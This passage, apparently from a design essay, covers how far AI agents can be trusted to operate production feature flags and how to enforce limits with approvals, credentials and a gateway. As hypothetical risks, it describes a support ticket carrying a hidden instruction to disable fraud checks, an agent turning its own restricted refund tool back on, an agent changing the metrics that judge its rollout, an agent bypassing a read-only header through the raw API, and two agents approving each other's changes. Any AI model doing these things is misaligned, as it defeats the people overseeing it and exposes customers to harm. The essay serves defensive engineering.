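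The worst targeting mistakes show customers private information, such as the prices another business negotiated, and restoring the old rule doesn't undo the disclosure. Segments, which are saved groups of customers that several flags can share, make such mistakes easier because an agent that edits the segment "business customers" for one feature also changes the targeting of every other flag that uses it. ConfigCat's *Approval Flow & Scheduled Changes* says that changes to segments don't need approval, even where changes to flags do.

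PostHog has a read-only tool that estimates how many users a targeting condition would affect before anyone applies it. If the agent means to add one customer and the estimate is 40,000, something is wrong. But a condition can match the expected number of users and still select the wrong customers. A team should therefore require human approval for targeting changes, except on flags that only staff can see.

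### Is switching off always safe?

Turning a flag off is mostly safe for a new feature at 1% rollout, but not for many other flags, as Cloudflare's kill switch outage showed. The usual argument for letting agents turn flags off depends on "off" being the safe state, so it doesn't apply to those other flags.

| Flag | What turning it off could do |
|---|---|
| `maintenance-mode` | Let customers place orders while engineers are changing the database |
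| `fraud-check` | Accept orders that the shop would have stopped |
| `premium-support` | Take away something customers have paid for |
| `new-order-format`, on for months | Send new orders to old code that can't read them |

The first example resembles a prompt PostHog suggests, which schedules `maintenance-mode` to turn off every Sunday at 2 a.m. If maintenance runs late one Sunday, the schedule reopens the site anyway, perhaps long after the agent's session has ended. An agent should therefore need the same permission to schedule a change as to make it immediately.

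An attacker may also want a flag turned off. A support ticket might contain a hidden instruction to turn off `fraud-check` because it is "causing payment errors." An agent allowed to turn off any flag could comply without exceeding its permissions.

LaunchDarkly points out that an agent can disable a misbehaving feature in milliseconds. If the agent has to wait 15 minutes for a person to approve the switch-off, the same 20-point fault causes 3,000 more failures when every user has the feature, but only 30 more when 1% do. The agent's speed therefore prevents the most failures for features released to everyone, but the old path for those features is also the least certain to work.

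Approving the switch-off in advance is a good way to avoid this. The team tests the old path in a drill, then approves a request to turn the flag off without applying the request. In ConfigCat, anyone with write access can apply an approved request, so an agent with that access could turn the flag off in an emergency without being able to approve requests. If someone changes the flag in the meantime, ConfigCat blocks the old request until its owner resolves the conflict, so the team would have to renew the approval after each stage of a rollout.

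An agent can turn off the flag for its own new feature without approval if the feature is rolled out to only a small percentage of users and no other flag depends on it. PostHog has a read-only tool that lists dependent flags. A person should decide whether to turn the flag back on, even if turning it off was a mistake. Otherwise, an agent reacting to unreliable metrics could turn the feature on and off repeatedly, and customers would keep losing it halfway through an order.

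### Deleting the record and removing the code

Deleting a flag's record too early can bring back the old behavior, as with the delivery prices. At worst, an agent deletes many records at once. Even if it only archived or soft-deleted them, a person has to work out which flags are missing before restoring them.

An agent that needs approval to disable a flag might also be able to delete it instead, with much the same result. ConfigCat blocks deletion of a flag while an open change request refers to it, but otherwise requires no approval. PostHog doesn't list deletion among the actions a team can require approval for. Datadog's *Feature Flags Approvals* avoids this problem by covering archiving as well as enabling, disabling and targeting.

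There is little reason to let an agent delete flags. A stale flag record does almost no harm once the code that used it is gone, so a person can delete it later. A team might automate deletion if its flag service kept deleted flags for several weeks and a program confirmed that nothing, including old phone apps, had evaluated the flag in that time.

Removing a flag's code is easier to supervise because the change goes through a pull request. The agent can search, edit and test freely. The worst mistake is keeping the wrong branch, which takes another deployment to reverse. DoorDash has an engineer confirm the flag's value first, and the published results are too few to justify dropping that check. A team could reconsider after several months in which engineers never corrected the proposed value and no merged removal caused a fault.

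### An agent that controls its own limits

The shop also has a customer-service agent with a refund tool, which can be disabled with the flag `agent-tool-refund`. One night, after a run of mistaken refunds, an engineer turns the flag off. The next morning, a customer asks for a refund, and the tool returns a message that it is unavailable. If the agent can also manage flags, it may look for the cause, find that `agent-tool-refund` is off, and turn it back on to finish the task. This can happen without an attacker, and each step looks like ordinary troubleshooting.

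Letting the agent restore its own refund tool defeats the purpose of the limit. The shop took the tool away because the agent had judged refunds badly, and the agent would use that same judgment to decide when to restore it.

Some existing products include tools that can change the settings of AI agents. LaunchDarkly's MCP server manages both ordinary flags and AgentControl configs, which are settings for AI agents. Customers can require approval for changes to either, but they have to set that up. Datadog has tools that change which tools an agent may use, and an empty list of allowed tools permits all of them. Somebody who cleared the list to remove an agent's access would instead give it access to every tool. An agent with permission to edit agents could presumably give itself the same access by clearing its own list.

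The rule for changing a flag has to depend on what the change does. An agent should be able to give up a power alone but not gain one without a person. Letting an agent turn its own flags off but never on works for `agent-tool-refund`, but it would fail if the shop also had a flag named `require-refund-approval`, which makes a person approve each refund. Turning that flag off would give the agent more power.

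A milder form of the conflict arises when an agent ships its own feature. In Cloudflare's example, the agent that wrote the code also decides whether the results are good enough to widen the rollout. If it has been instructed to reach all customers by Friday, a bad metric is an obstacle to meeting that deadline. Flagsmith's beta tools let an agent update the properties of an experiment's metrics, so the agent might be able to change the measure as well as the feature. Someone else should therefore choose the metrics, thresholds and alarms used to judge the rollout, and the agent should have no write access to them.

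### Enforced limits and written instructions

FeatBit provides a sample contract that lists what an agent may do freely, what needs approval and what it must never do unattended. It suggests putting the contract in a file that the agent reads, such as `AGENTS.md`. This helps with ordinary work because the agent will usually follow the contract and ask before doing something risky. But the contract is still text in the agent's input, like the eleven warnings that failed to protect the database at Replit. FeatBit agrees that text isn't enough where access must be impossible, and its *How to Use an MCP Server for Feature Flag Operations* says to enforce those limits with access controls, network policy and the scope of the API token.

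Settings in the agent's client are somewhat stronger than instructions, but an agent may be able to get around them. PostHog's read-only mode hides every tool that writes, and a team can turn it on in a configuration file:

```
"headers": {
  "Authorization": "Bearer KEY_THAT_CAN_ALSO_WRITE",
  "x-posthog-read-only": "true"
}
```

The setting hides the tools, but it doesn't change what the key can do. A coding agent that can read this file and run commands could send a request directly to PostHog's API. PostHog also warns that "pinning" an agent to a project only sets where it starts, and the agent can still switch to any other project its login can reach. If the login itself is limited to certain projects, PostHog refuses requests for any others.

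Confirmation steps also vary. PostHog lets an agent approve change requests for its user after the user types "confirm" in the chat. LaunchDarkly's tool for applying an approved AgentControl change never approves anything, according to Scalekit, but it requires the argument `confirm: true`. The agent fills in that argument, so it doesn't by itself prove that a person agreed. For its governance tools, which don't cover flags, Datadog shows the user the exact change and asks again if any value differs. That would be a good design for flags too, though a credential that can't make the change is safer.

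The flag service's credentials and approval rules apply no matter how the agent sends its request. ConfigCat's MCP server has the same permissions as the API credential it uses, so the choice of credential matters more than the choice of tools. ConfigCat's *Change Requests (Approval flow & Scheduled changes)* includes operations for approving and applying requests. If two agents use two engineers' credentials, one could propose a change and the other approve it, and the log would record agreement between two people. An agent's credential should therefore not allow it to approve requests, bypass approval or invite members.

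A team can test the limits it sets on an agent by giving an engineer the agent's credential in a copy of the production setup and asking them to break each rule. If the engineer can break a rule, the system isn't enforcing it, so it works only if the agent chooses to follow it.

### Permissions for an agent that ships a feature

In staging, where no real customers are affected, the shop could let the agent that builds `locker-delivery` operate flags freely, using a separate credential.

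| Operation in production | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Create the flag while off | Act alone, using a new name | A gateway refuses used names and any percentage above zero |
| Turn it on for up to 5% | Act alone | The gateway enforces the ceiling, and an automatic rule can turn the flag off |
| Widen it past 5% | Propose | The gateway waits for a person |
| Turn it off at 5% or less | Act alone, but not turn it back on | The gateway records the stop |
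| Turn off a feature with more users | Act alone if the team has approved this in advance; otherwise propose | The gateway checks a list that only people can edit |
| Change targeting | Propose, with an estimate of the users affected | The gateway waits for a person |
| Delete the record | Propose | The gateway waits for a person |
| Remove the code | Open a pull request | The repository lets only the flag's owner merge it |
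| Change a flag that limits the agent | Nothing | The agent's credential can't reach that project |

The gateway is a small program between the agent and the flag service. The shop needs one because PostHog's approval policies, for example, apply to a whole project and can't express a rule such as "only flags that this agent created." FeatBit recommends building such workflows on a flag service's programming interface, with validation and policy checks. The core of the gateway might look like this:

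```
function decide(change, flag) {
  if (change.project === "agent-limits") return "refuse";
  if (change.type === "create") {
    return change.percent === 0 && isNewName(change.name) ? "allow" : "refuse";
  }
  if (change.type === "switch off" && flag.offApproved) return "allow";
  if (flag.createdBy !== change.agent || flag.percent > 5) return "ask";
  if (change.type === "switch off") return "allow";
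  if (change.type === "set percentage" && change.percent <= 5 && !flag.stopped) {
    return "allow";
  }
  return "ask";   // targeting, deletion and everything else
}
```

Only the gateway holds the credential that can change production flags, and the agent can only read them. The last line matters most because it sends any unanticipated operation to a person. The program also has to take `change.agent` from the agent's login, because an agent that supplied this value itself could claim to have created any flag.

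The gateway is another program that can fail, so engineers keep their own access to the flag service in case they need to operate flags without it.

### Incidents and evidence for more autonomy

There seems to be no published account of an AI agent causing harm by changing a production feature flag. The Kiro outages are probably the nearest case, but they involved other kinds of change. Agents have also deleted production databases, as at PocketOS and Replit, but those deletions did not involve feature flags.

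This absence is weak evidence that the practice is safe. Agent access to flags is new, and companies rarely publish small incidents. An agent that uses an engineer's login may also appear in the log as that engineer, so the engineer may be blamed for the agent's changes. A Microsoft guide recommends that teams connecting agents to Datadog in production create keys from a service account instead of a personal one, which would make an agent's changes easier to identify.

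Published successes are just as hard to find. LaunchDarkly describes a code cleanup that its engineer thought was safe but put behind a flag anyway. The company's system began a rollout automatically and reversed it after 13 of 243 users with the new code had seen errors, compared with none of 250 users without it. If the new code had made no difference, all 13 affected users would have been in the group with the new code only about once in 12,000 times, ignoring the effect of repeated checks. This result supports automatic switch-off, but a monitoring rule made the decision, so it doesn't show that an agent would have done the same.

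FeatBit suggests widening an agent's access over four weeks. The agent first reads flags, then changes them in staging, then prepares production changes, and finally makes a few of them. The order is sensible, but the number of decisions matters more than the number of weeks. A team could have the agent record what it would do at each stage of a rollout while a person makes the actual decision, then compare their choices. If the agent makes 300 decisions without a mistake, the team can be fairly confident that its error rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would do this only 5% of the time. At 20 decisions a week, reaching 300 takes 15 weeks.

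Even then, most of those decisions would be easy. If 5% of them concern a faulty feature, the agent has seen only 15 real faults. An agent that misses 18% of faults would still catch all 15 about one time in 20. Waiting for more faults in production would take years, so the team should introduce faults deliberately in staging. Some should leave the error count unchanged, such as a locker price that is too low. The team should also include a few healthy features with noisy metrics, which the agent should leave on.
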